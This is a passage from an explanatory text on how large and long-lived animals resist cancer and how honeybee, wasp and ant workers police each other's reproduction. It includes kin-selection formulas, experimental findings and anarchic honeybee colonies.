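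This objection weakens the claim that growing larger produced the extra protection. Compton and colleagues went further in a second letter, *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (Compton, Boddy and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed the data and found no link between the change in body size and malignant tumours in either birds or mammals. They also argued that Butler and colleagues' model adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers however many animals pathologists examined. But the published methods describe a model whose effects multiply. Compton and colleagues' own method also relies on percentages, which Lynch considers unsuitable when so many species have few or no recorded cancers. It therefore remains uncertain whether rapid size evolution goes with stronger defences.

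### How elephants, whales and mole-rats resist cancer

Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, and their cells are more likely than those of other mammals to undergo apoptosis (programmed cell death) when their DNA is damaged. An elephant can tolerate losing damaged cells early because it has so many others, provided that stem cells can replace them.

The extra copies do not make elephants immune to tumours. *Why Elephants Don’t Get Cancer but Ferrets Do*, also from the American Association for Cancer Research, lists the Asian elephant among the ten species with the highest tumour rates. Compton and colleagues cite two estimates that about 41% of Asian elephants have tumours of some kind, but the corresponding estimates for malignant tumours differ widely, at 0.4% and 14.6%. Two of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases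 of cancer* say that African elephants, which are larger, have fewer tumours than Asian ones.

A stronger response to damage also does not explain differences in tumour rates between species in general. Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation and a DNA-damaging drug. Neither the amount of cell death nor how much division slowed significantly predicted how common tumours were in each species, although 15 species is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

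Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years and lack the extra *TP53* copies. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous, not more as the researchers had expected. However, whale tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours, and whale cells repaired broken DNA more often and more accurately.

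The whale cells also contained large amounts of CIRBP, a protein made in response to cold. Human cells repaired DNA breaks better when the researchers added the whale version. Fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and resisted radiation. The whales therefore seem to stop potential cheaters from arising, whereas elephants are better known for destroying them. The evidence comes mainly from cells in dishes and from flies, so it does not show how much CIRBP reduces cancer in a living whale.

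A modest improvement in DNA repair could greatly reduce cancer risk. If a cancer needs five mutations, halving the mutation rate reduces the risk per cell about 32-fold, or 16-fold if the whale's cells need only four.

Long-lived mammals in general accumulate mutations more slowly. *From mice to humans* describes a 2022 study by Cagan and colleagues that sequenced DNA from the gut lining of 16 species. The longer a species lived, the fewer mutations its cells gained each year, so the number per cell at the end of life varied only about threefold across species, while body mass varied about 40,000-fold.

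This could largely explain why long-lived species don't have far more cancer, but it does not explain why large ones don't. If a mouse cell and a giraffe cell end their lives with similar numbers of mutations, the giraffe still has vastly more cells in which a cancer-causing combination of mutations could occur. Large animals must also have some other defence, such as cells that need more mutations to become cancerous, a lower threshold for destroying damaged cells, or better policing by the immune system.

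One such addition may be switching off telomerase, which limits how often cells can divide. Dujon and colleagues note that rodent species weighing more than 10 kg, like humans, do this in most of their body cells. Bats seem to rely more on policing by other cells. They have strong immune systems, but Simons cites evidence that long-lived bats have relatively few barriers within their cells to excessive division.

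Large size may itself protect an animal from cancer, without any new defence evolving. A tumour has to grow bigger to kill a large animal, which gives mutant cells inside it more time to evolve ways of exploiting the rest of the tumour. Dujon and colleagues mention growths of such cells, called "hypertumours", as a possible reason why malignant tumours do worse in large hosts, but this is still a hypothesis.

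The naked mole-rat is small but exceptionally long-lived, so its defences against cancer must last. Its cells stop dividing unusually early when they touch their neighbours, and they produce a protective form of hyaluronic acid, a substance that fills the space between cells. *Cancer across the tree of life* reported in 2015 that more than 380 necropsies had found no malignant tumours. If those animals were a fair sample, the true rate was probably below 0.8%. Researchers have since described a few tumours, but in Butler and colleagues' analysis no other bird or mammal fell as far below its predicted cancer rate.

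Erten and colleagues suggest that the mole-rats' social life helps to explain their resistance to cancer. The mole-rats live in colonies in which one female, the queen, breeds and the others work. A worker can become a breeder later, so avoiding cancer for longer improves its chance of leaving offspring.

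## How honeybee workers police each other's eggs

Honeybee workers can reproduce only by laying unfertilised eggs, which normally develop into males, called drones. The queen stores sperm, so she can also lay fertilised eggs, which develop into females, either queens or workers.

Yet in colonies with a queen, only about one adult drone in a thousand is a worker's son. The main reason is worker policing, in which workers destroy eggs laid by other workers or attack the workers that lay them.

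### Sons, brothers and nephews

A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he inherited the same copy of a gene as one picked at random from her two copies. She passes half of her copies to each son, so her relatedness to a son is 0.5. Males laid by the queen are her brothers. Half of the worker's copies came from the queen, who had an even chance of passing the same copy to a son, so the worker's relatedness to a brother is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

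Other workers' sons are her nephews, and her relatedness to them depends on how many males the queen mated with. A drone has only one set of chromosomes, which makes all his sperm identical, so workers with the same father share everything they got from him and half of what they got from their mother. Their relatedness is 0.75. For workers with different fathers it is 0.25. If k unrelated males father equal numbers of workers, a worker shares her father with a fraction 1/k of the others, and her average relatedness to them is 1/4 + 1/(2k). Each of them passes half of her genes to a son, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

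1/8 + 1/(4k)

| Queen's mates (k) | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Which of the last two is closer kin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Another worker's son |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Queen's son |

When a queen mates with more than two males, workers are on average more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons. Christopher Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should then stop each other from reproducing, and Francis Ratnieks turned the idea into a genetic model in 1988, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. In the model, policing could also evolve when queens had fewer mates if it made the colony more productive.

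Males rarely father equal numbers of workers, so biologists replace k with an effective number of mates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each male's share of the workers. A queen whose three mates father 80%, 10% and 10% of the workers has an effective number of 1.5, which is too low to favour policing through relatedness alone. Honeybee queens are far above the threshold. In *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, Châline (2004) cites an average of 13.8 mates and an effective number of 12.4, which puts a worker's relatedness to her nephews at about 0.145.

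A worker's own sons are her closest male relatives, so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs. The colony can therefore end up rearing almost only the queen's sons, even if no worker is impartial.

### From laying to eating

For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed policing in eight wasp nests with small cameras under the combs. A worker took a little under two minutes to lay an egg. Other workers looked into cells for two or three seconds at a time, but a worker that ate an egg kept her head in the cell for about 40 seconds.

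The first experimental evidence came from honeybees in 1989, when Ratnieks and Visscher put worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies into colonies with a queen. The workers there discriminated strongly against these male eggs, and fewer than 1 in 100 would have survived to develop. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that in earlier experiments, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about 50% of queen-laid ones.

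When the 2014 researchers left queen-laid eggs where they were, workers removed only 9.6% from the large cells used for drones and 4.1% from worker cells over two days. The queen refilled 85% of the emptied drone cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells within three days, so only about 1.5% of the cells lost an egg without soon getting another. Losing half of the queen's eggs would make policing very wasteful, but that figure came from experiments in which researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies.

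Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay eggs in normal colonies, using four queens with an uncommon form of an enzyme. A new egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so any egg with a form the queen lacked must have come from a worker. Such eggs made up 1.9% of the male eggs collected within two hours of laying, but only 0.26% of those collected after a night.

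Visscher also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. Half were gone in less than half an hour. After allowing for eggs that workers had already eaten, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of all male eggs, although anything from 4% to 14% would fit the data. Since only 0.1% of adult drones are workers' sons, about 99% of worker-laid eggs must die before adulthood.

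Workers may still eat more of the queen's male eggs than of each other's. Of 1,000 male eggs, about 70 come from workers and 930 from the queen. If workers eat 99% of the worker-laid eggs and 9.6% of the queen-laid ones, they destroy 69 and 89 respectively. Immune cells face the same problem when healthy cells vastly outnumber cancerous ones, but a colony can replace an egg much more easily than a body can replace a damaged organ.

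Policing must slow down as eggs age, because at the rate Visscher measured, practically no worker-laid egg would survive the three days before hatching. Either workers become less selective about older eggs, or the remaining eggs are the ones most like the queen's. Once the eggs hatch, workers treat the queen's larvae and other workers' larvae alike.

Policing normally stops if the queen dies and the colony fails to replace her. With no new queen-laid eggs to favour, a worker gains nothing by eating other workers' eggs, and the colony rears a last batch of males before it dies out. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony*, by Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, describes a colony that continued to police. About 13% of its workers had active ovaries and they laid many eggs, but the colony reared no males.

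### How workers recognise eggs

Workers seem to recognise the queen's eggs by a chemical mark. According to *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*, the honeybee mark was still unidentified in 2009, although researchers had suggested esters from the Dufour's gland, which opens near the sting. Rare honeybee workers that escape policing lay eggs with high levels of similar esters. This supports the suggestion but does not prove that the esters protect the eggs.

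Bumblebees lay several eggs in each wax cell, and the cell as well as the eggs affects whether workers destroy them. In *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012) swapped eggs between cells built by queens and workers, then put the cells into other colonies. Workers destroyed all 24 cells in which both the wax and the eggs came from workers, and 67–83% of the cells in which the queen had supplied the wax, the eggs or both. These rates are high partly because the experiment itself provoked attacks. Workers destroyed a third of their own colony's cells when the researchers just took the eggs out and put them back.

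Workers can also learn which eggs to accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) describes an experiment on queenless groups of carpenter ants. At the start, at most 4% of worker-laid eggs survived for a day in any group. After nine weeks, 77% survived in groups that had regularly received worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in groups given queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups given none. Learning could help a colony start rearing workers' sons after it loses its queen. It could also weaken policing where cheating is common, because workers would get used to the cheaters' eggs.

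Faking the queen's mark may be risky for a common wasp worker. The same hormone controls a female's fertility and her production of the chemicals that mark queen-laid eggs. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* suggests that a worker that gave her eggs a queen-like smell might acquire the smell herself, which would reveal to other workers that she was fertile. However, later mutations could separate the two effects, as they could with the amoebae's adhesion gene.

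### Queens, ants and bumblebees

A honeybee colony can contain 50,000 workers, far too many for the queen to police, but queens do police workers in many species with small colonies. A queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her workers' sons, so she gains by eating workers' eggs regardless of how many males she mated with.

Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks filmed tree wasp colonies of 37 to 184 workers, in which the workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91% of the worker-laid eggs were gone, compared with 4% of the queen-laid eggs. The queen and the workers each did about half of the egg-eating. Both also attacked workers as they laid, and stopped about a fifth of all attempts.

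Attacking a worker that lays can have a more lasting effect than eating her egg, because she can lay another. Workers of some ponerine ants attack nestmates that lay, which can make the victims' ovaries shrink. Honeybee workers can detect active ovaries too, and may also attack the workers that have them. Dijkstra and colleagues (2010) found that workers of the leafcutter ant *Acromyrmex echinatior* destroy each other's eggs but leave the layers alone.

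Some of the workers that police eggs also cheat by laying their own. Zanette and colleagues watched ten colonies of the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* late in the season, when workers laid 69% of the eggs. The bees ate about 93% of the worker-laid eggs and few, if any, of the queens' eggs. Queens ate 49% of the destroyed eggs, workers seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%. Among dissected workers, 17 of the 22 egg-eaters had active ovaries, compared with 36 of the 96 others.

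A bumblebee queen mates only once, so her workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. Zanette and colleagues conclude that policing in this species almost certainly began as competition between laying workers, each removing rivals' eggs to make room for her own. If so, it did not begin as enforcement as Ågren and colleagues define it, because their definition excludes purely selfish egg-eating.

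This explanation leaves a puzzle, because a laying worker should prefer to eat the queen's male eggs. She gains 0.25 in relatedness if her son replaces a brother, but only 0.125 if he replaces a nephew. Queens spend more time at the cells where they lay, which may help protect their eggs.

### Controlling which larvae become queens

Honeybee workers also use food and cell size to control which larvae become queens. Nurse bees feed royal jelly to larvae in the large queen cells, while larvae in the smaller worker cells get too little food to become queens.

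Without this control, many more larvae should become queens, because a female is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters' offspring. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give the share of females that would develop into queens if each could choose for herself as

(1 − r_f) / (1 + r_m)

where r_f is a female's relatedness to her sisters and r_m her relatedness to the colony's males. The formula applies to bees that found new colonies by swarming, and it balances the larva's gain from becoming a queen against the colony's loss of a worker. For honeybees, with r_f = 0.3 and r_m = 0.25, it gives 0.7/1.25 = 56%. The actual share is about 0.01%.

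Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* produce far too many queens. They rear queens and workers in identical closed cells, so the nurses can't underfeed particular larvae. If the mother mated once, the formula predicts a 20% share of queens, close to the highest found in these bees. The workers kill the surplus queens, but only after the colony has used food to raise them. Honeybee nurses avoid this waste because a larva can't find more food or move to a bigger cell. In some other stingless bees, a few larvae escape control by developing into dwarf queens in worker cells.

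### Other explanations for egg-eating

Pirk and other biologists suggested that honeybees eat worker-laid eggs because many of them are dead or dying. Studies disagree about whether worker-laid eggs hatch less often, but queenless colonies can rear large numbers of workers' sons, so most of the eggs cannot be defective. An experiment showed that workers do not police dead eggs laid by the queen, which is strong evidence that they respond to who laid the egg rather than whether it is alive. In bumblebees, Zanette and colleagues found that almost equal shares of the queen's male eggs (61%) and the workers' eggs (58%) hatched.

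Policing could also help workers to rear more sisters. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, note that killing males as eggs shifts the sex ratio towards females and wastes few resources. Worker-laid eggs are an easy target because they are all male, while a queen-laid egg may be a sister. This explanation works best where queens mate once, since a worker's relatedness is then 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. In a honeybee colony with ten fathers, her relatedness is 0.30 to sisters and 0.25 to brothers, so she gains much less from extra females.

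Policing may also make the colony more productive, because workers that lay eggs do less work. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) presents this as an alternative to explaining policing by relatedness alone, though a later comparison of more than 100 species found that relatedness does matter. The benefit probably varies between species. An experiment in *Bombus terrestris* found that worker reproduction does little or no harm to the colony.

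Cape honeybees are a useful test of whether relatedness explains policing, because their workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females. A worker is equally related to these females and to the queen's daughters, so eating another worker's eggs does not make the brood more closely related to her. In *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that the workers police anyway. They may do so because policing makes the colony more productive, or because they inherited the behaviour from ancestors whose workers laid only male eggs.

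## Relatedness or enforcement: why insect workers rarely reproduce

Egg-eating explains why honeybee workers' eggs rarely survive, but it does not directly explain why so few workers lay them. In 1993, Ratnieks reported dissecting 10,634 workers from 17 colonies with a queen. Only 0.07% of them, about seven bees, had active ovaries.

Kinship seems a poor explanation for why workers rarely lay eggs. A worker that lays does less for her relatives, but honeybee workers are related to each other by only about 0.3 because their mother mates with many males. Alternatively, few workers may lay because policing makes laying pointless.

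### How many workers should lay

In *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (2004), Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues calculated how many workers would lay eggs if nobody policed them. They assumed that a laying worker does no other work, so the colony rears fewer young queens and males. The assumption roughly fits the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp whose laying workers never foraged in queenless nests. Queenless colonies of three wasp species reared only 50–75% as much brood as colonies of the same size with a queen.

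Ratnieks and Wenseleers give a short derivation from Hamilton's rule. Suppose a colony has e laying workers and w others. A worker that switches to laying replaces about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, and reduces the colony's output by about 1/w. Switching pays if

(r_son − r_male)/e > (r_sister + r_male)/w

where each r is her relatedness to that kind of offspring, and r_male is the average for the colony's males.

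In a large colony without policing, the layers greatly outnumber the queen, so almost all males are workers' sons. This doubles the genetic value of a male relative to a female. He now passes on his genes through his worker daughters' sons, as well as through daughters that become queens. On this scale, a son is worth 1 to a worker, while a nephew and a sister are each worth r, the relatedness among workers. The condition becomes

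(1 − r)/e > 2r/w

If r is 0.3 and 10 workers in 100 are laying, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.0067, so laying pays ten times as well as working. Laying stops spreading when the two sides are equal, which happens when the share of workers that lay is

(1 − r)/(1 + r)

This gives 14% if the queen mated once (r = 0.75), 33% if she mated twice (r = 0.5) and 54% if she mated with ten males (r = 0.3).

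Kinship could reduce laying further if each layer did more harm to the colony. Wenseleers and colleagues model this by making colony output proportional to (1 − z)^k, where z is the share of workers that lay and a higher k means more harm. But k would have to be about 1,165 to bring the predicted share of honeybee workers that lay down to one in 1,000. A single layer among 1,000 workers would then destroy more than two-thirds of the colony's output, which is implausible.

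### How policing removes the incentive

Policing reduces the number of sons a layer gains, while the colony still loses her work. Let S be the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid ones. In a colony of n workers, suppose the queen lays male eggs q times as fast as one laying worker would. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues show that laying doesn't pay for even the first worker to try it if

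S < q(1 + 4r)/n

A honeybee colony has an estimated 35,000 workers and a queen who lays 25 times as many eggs as a laying worker. For selection to favour workers that lay no eggs, worker-laid eggs must survive at less than 0.16% of the rate of queen-laid eggs, so policing must be more than 99.8% effective. In the European hornet, with 400 workers and a queen who lays 2.5 times as many eggs as a laying worker, 97.7% is enough, because one worker's labour matters more in a small colony.

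Worker restraint in response to policing is called "acquiescence". If laying workers leave too few surviving sons to make up for their lost work, selection gradually removes the tendency to lay, so workers don't have to foresee that their eggs will die.

However, the measured effectiveness of policing is about 98.4% in honeybees, which falls short of the threshold. The model's formula shows how much this matters:

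| Effectiveness of policing | Predicted share of honeybee workers that lay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 98.4% | 49% |
| 99.5% | 39% |
| 99.8% | 14% |
| Above 99.84% | 0% |

Policing has little effect until it is almost perfect, because when thousands of workers lay eggs, many survive even if most are destroyed. If 17,000 workers lay and 1.6% of their eggs survive, they still produce about 11 times as many males as the queen. Each laying worker then competes mainly with other laying workers, whose eggs are just as likely to die.

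The model therefore shows how policing could stop workers from laying, but with these numbers it does not explain the restraint of honeybees. Errors in measuring policing probably do not fully account for the discrepancy, because even the top of Visscher's range for the share of male eggs that workers lay (14%) raises the estimated effectiveness only to about 99.2%. The model also leaves out attacks on laying workers, which could discourage them further. A laying worker may also do more harm than the model assumes. If she harmed the colony as much as the loss of ten workers, policing that was 98.4% effective would be about enough.

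### Comparing ten species

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tested whether fewer workers lay where policing is more effective. They compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, using dissections to count workers with active ovaries. Five of the species show the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, queenless |
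|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). More workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related (correlation 0.82), the opposite of what we would expect from kinship alone. Policing can explain this, because it tended to be more effective in species with lower relatedness. Both correlations remained after the researchers accounted for shared ancestry.

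Ten species is a small sample, and causation could run partly in the other direction. Where few workers lay, their nestmates have fewer eggs to find and may destroy a larger share of them.

### What happens without a queen

Colonies that lose their queen provide a better test, because policing normally lapses while the workers' relatedness stays the same. In these colonies, the share of workers with active ovaries rises from 0.07% to 36% in honeybees and from 1% to 30% in common wasps. Queenless colonies also show the effect of kinship, with fewer workers laying eggs in species where relatedness is higher (correlation −0.79 across the ten species).

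Losing the queen also makes worker laying less harmful, because the colony can no longer rear new queens and each laying worker reduces only the output of males. The predicted share of workers that lay without policing is therefore higher in a queenless colony, at 1 − r. For honeybees, this would raise the share from 54% to 70%, an increase of less than a third, whereas the observed share rises about 500-fold.

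Removing the queen also removes her scent, which some biologists have suggested directly suppresses workers' ovaries. Wenseleers and colleagues think workers only use the scent to detect whether a queen is present, because they change their laying in the way that best serves their own interests. This is plausible, but removing the queen does not separate the two effects.

The kinship model ranks species better than it predicts how many workers lay. For queenless honeybee colonies it predicts that 70% of workers lay, but the observed figure, as rounded by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, is 40%. They describe this as close to the predicted 54%, but that prediction is for an unpoliced colony with a queen. The model also predicts 49% for queenless common wasps and 32% for queenless hornets, well above the observed 30% and 12%. The predictions may be too high because laying wastes more of the colony's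 effort than the model assumes.

Even so, queenless colonies have far more egg-laying workers than they need. Workers often lay several eggs in the same cell, although only one male can grow there.

The paper wasp differs because its policing is weak even with a queen, and losing her doesn't increase egg laying. The 2004 paper reported that 14% of workers laid eggs with a queen and 25% without one, exactly as the model predicts for a colony without policing. The later comparison's figure of 32% doesn't fit that prediction.

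### Bees that control their own caste

In *Melipona* stingless bees, larvae determine their own caste. Usually 5–14% of females become queens, but in some cases up to 20% do. The caste formula predicts 20% if the queen produces the colony's males and 14% if the workers do.

Killing surplus *Melipona* queens is a weaker deterrent than it might seem, because all queens grow up in ordinary cells and the killing does not single out cheaters. A colony also still needs an occasional queen, so each larva that becomes one has a chance of being chosen.

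Another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, rears normal queens in large cells, and its workers kill most of the dwarf queens that develop in worker cells. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens reared but only 22% of those that head colonies, so a dwarf's chance of heading a colony is about 5% of a normal queen's. Only 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens. Dwarfs also lay fewer eggs, which is a further deterrent. When queens mate only once, a female does better as a worker if she would produce less than 75% as many offspring as a full sister that became a normal queen.

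Some termites also produce too many breeders when nothing stops them. After the royal pair dies, the colony needs only one replacement of each sex, but many individuals moult into replacements and the surplus are killed.

### Why workers police

Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. If relatedness is the main reason, queens should produce most of the males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and workers should produce most of them in other species. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) tested this prediction with genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps.

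Hammond and Keller found no significant effect of relatedness on the share of males that workers produced, and the slight trend was opposite to the predicted direction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Yet in 30 of these, workers produced less than 10% of the males. They concluded that policing must also evolve because it makes colonies more efficient.

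Relatedness should favour policing in only seven of the study's 50 species, and some of these were closely related honeybees that may have inherited policing from one ancestor. Once shared ancestry was taken into account, the test that divided species into two groups had only three independent comparisons. A second test, which used the exact difference in relatedness, had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect but could have missed a smaller one.

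Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a larger comparison that did find an effect of relatedness. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up on average 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Among 48 species with data on worker policing, it was also more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons. Both results held after allowing for the species' shared ancestry.

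The larger study is good evidence that relatedness matters, but it also supports part of Hammond and Keller's argument. Even where relatedness favours workers' sons, queens produce 86% of males. Policing by the queen partly explains this, and there is strong evidence that workers police each other in the hornet even though most queens mate once. In other species, such as the lower attine ants, which grow fungus for food, biologists don't know whether policing occurs.

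Comparisons within species also give mixed results. Workers of the Saxon wasp police only in colonies whose queen mated several times, as the relatedness hypothesis predicts. But Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which male parentage contradicts the prediction. In three of them, workers adjust the colony's sex ratio according to relatedness, so they can apparently detect relatedness but don't use it to decide whose sons to rear.

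Efficiency is harder to test, because eating an egg does not send the worker that laid it back to work, although attacking her might. Egg-eating can also prevent the colony from rearing too many males. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), a mathematical study of policing mutations, found that the relatedness argument is not robust, so the number of times a queen mates does not reliably predict whether her workers should police.

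### How worker castes began

Relatedness probably mattered most when worker castes first evolved. If a queen mates once, her daughters are on average as related to their siblings as to their own offspring (0.5), so helping their mother can evolve if it is even slightly more productive than breeding alone. If the queen mates with ten males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.275, and a helper has to raise about 1.8 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up.

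Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested whether workers evolved in families of this kind. They used the mating habits of 267 living species to reconstruct those of the ancestors of eight lineages of ants, bees and wasps that are eusocial, meaning that their societies are divided into breeders and helpers. In every lineage, the ancestral queens had probably mated with a single male, with an estimated chance below 5% that they had not.

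Queens with an effective number of more than two mates appeared only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate. Those workers could not leave to found colonies, so a fall in relatedness could no longer return the species to solitary life. Lower relatedness could still encourage workers to lay male eggs, which would make policing more useful.

The biologist E. O. Wilson had argued that close kinship was a consequence of eusociality rather than a cause. In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, he objected that the study by Hughes and colleagues left out many lineages that never became eusocial. This is a fair criticism, because single mating may be just as common among solitary insects. The study also could not show whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved alongside it. But its results count against Wilson's suggestion that the first colonies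 had low relatedness.

Bonifacii and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that haplodiploidy favors the evolution of eusociality*, did include solitary insects, but they tested a different explanation. Biologists have long debated whether eusociality is more likely to evolve in ants, bees and wasps because their males develop from unfertilised eggs. The study found no such effect in 5,678 insect species. Eusociality has evolved unusually often in ants, bees and wasps, but the researchers note that single mating, parental care or a powerful sting could explain that equally well.

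There is little evidence that coercion created the first workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that a daughter forced to rear full siblings loses nothing genetically if she is as productive as she would be alone. She would have no reason to resist, so if eusociality usually arose through coercion, it should be more common than it is. Queens in some simple insect societies do coerce their daughters, but these societies are often tens of millions of years old, so the coercion could have evolved after the workers did.

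### How far the two explanations compete

Relatedness and enforcement are competing explanations of why so few workers lay eggs today. For honeybees, enforcement is the better explanation, because relatedness alone would leave about half the workers laying.

But policing deters workers only if they gain something from working. In the condition for complete restraint, a worker that lays eggs loses only by rearing fewer brothers and sisters. If she were unrelated to the queen's brood, this loss would be zero, and laying would benefit her as long as any of her eggs could survive.

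In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that workers are completely sterile in 42% of 546 ant species. Workers had less capacity to reproduce in species with larger colonies, but among 60 species this capacity was unrelated to how many males the queen mated with. The researchers did not measure policing, so their results do not settle the dispute over why it evolved.

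In 95% of the species with data, workers produced no offspring in a normal colony with a queen, although workers in many of these species were still able to reproduce. Generations of effective policing may eventually lead to complete sterility, but nobody knows whether the ancestors of today's sterile workers were policed.

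## Workers that escape policing: anarchic and Cape honeybees

Policing makes laying eggs almost pointless for an ordinary honeybee worker, but the few workers that can evade it face little competition. In rare "anarchic" colonies, workers' eggs survive alongside the queen's. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, invade other colonies and often destroy them.

### Colonies full of workers' sons

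Beekeepers often fit a hive with a queen excluder, a grid that workers can pass through but the larger queen cannot. Occasionally they find hundreds of male larvae above it, although a healthy queen is laying below. Biologists call such colonies anarchistic, or anarchic. Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described one from Australia in 1994, and *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002) cites an estimate that one in every 1,000 to 10,000 colonies is anarchistic.

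Châline and colleagues analysed DNA from a British anarchistic colony of about 30,000 workers. At least 95 of the 96 male pupae sampled above the queen excluder were workers' sons, as were 11 of the 24 sampled below it, where the queen could also lay. The researchers estimated that workers produced about 75% of the colony's males, compared with 0.1% in a normal colony. Without the excluder, the share would probably have been closer to half, though with a sample of only 24 it could have been anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

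Anarchic workers develop active ovaries even when a queen and her brood are present, and other workers tend to leave their eggs alone. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, compared the survival of different eggs in normal and anarchistic colonies. Few eggs from ordinary workers lasted more than two hours. Eggs from anarchic workers survived much better, and in some trials they survived as well as the queen's eggs did.

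The queen-like esters on these eggs may protect them. Anarchic workers also make more 9-HDA, a queen pheromone, in their mandibular glands, according to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*.

Disguise is only part of the explanation, because anarchistic colonies were also less strict about eggs from ordinary workers. Their workers may have inherited a weaker tendency to police, or they may have grown used to workers' eggs, as carpenter ants do.

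### Why anarchy stays rare

Anarchy is heritable, and biologists at the University of Sydney bred a line of bees in which up to 41% of 14-day-old workers have active ovaries. In *Four quantitative trait loci that influence worker sterility in the honeybee*, Oxley, Thompson and Oldroyd (2008) ruled out simple recessive inheritance and found four regions of the genome that together explain about 25% of the variation in worker sterility. Other genes or environmental differences must account for the rest.

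A worker's father clearly affects how likely she is to have sons. In each of two Australian colonies, the daughters of a single male produced most of the workers' sons (98% in one and 84–92% in the other). The British colony had at least 16 fathers, and the daughters of at least eight of them had sons. One of these eight had sired only 2 of the 94 workers sampled, yet his daughters produced 27 of the 75 males that the researchers could assign to a particular father's daughters.

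The number of families that lay determines whether anarchy benefits even the workers that practise it. If the daughters of a single father do all the laying, their average relatedness to the workers' sons is 0.375. If the daughters of two fathers share the laying equally, it falls to 0.25, the same as their relatedness to the queen's sons, and with more than two families it is lower still. In the British colony, average relatedness to all the colony's males was 0.208 for workers in the laying families and 0.193 for workers in the other families. The laying families therefore did better than the others, but every family would have done better if no worker had laid.

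The genes a worker inherited from her father gain the most. None of the queen's sons inherits them, but each of the worker's own sons has an even chance of doing so. A gene from her mother is equally likely to be in a brother or a son, so it gains nothing when a son replaces a brother. It loses when a nephew replaces a brother, because a nephew has only a one in four chance of carrying it. Châline and colleagues compare anarchy to a selfish gene and expect other genes that restore sterility to evolve.

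Anarchic workers also do less work. Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd (2004), in *Measuring the cost of worker reproduction in honeybees*, placed anarchic and ordinary workers in both kinds of colony and found a small but significant difference in how much they worked. The researchers think this difference contributes to the poor survival of anarchistic colonies.

A small difference in work probably doesn't fully explain why anarchy is rare, which Châline and colleagues call a puzzle. The trait's complicated inheritance may be part of the reason. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or so males, mostly from other colonies, so her workers would rarely inherit the full combination of genes from both parents.

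### Workers that clone themselves

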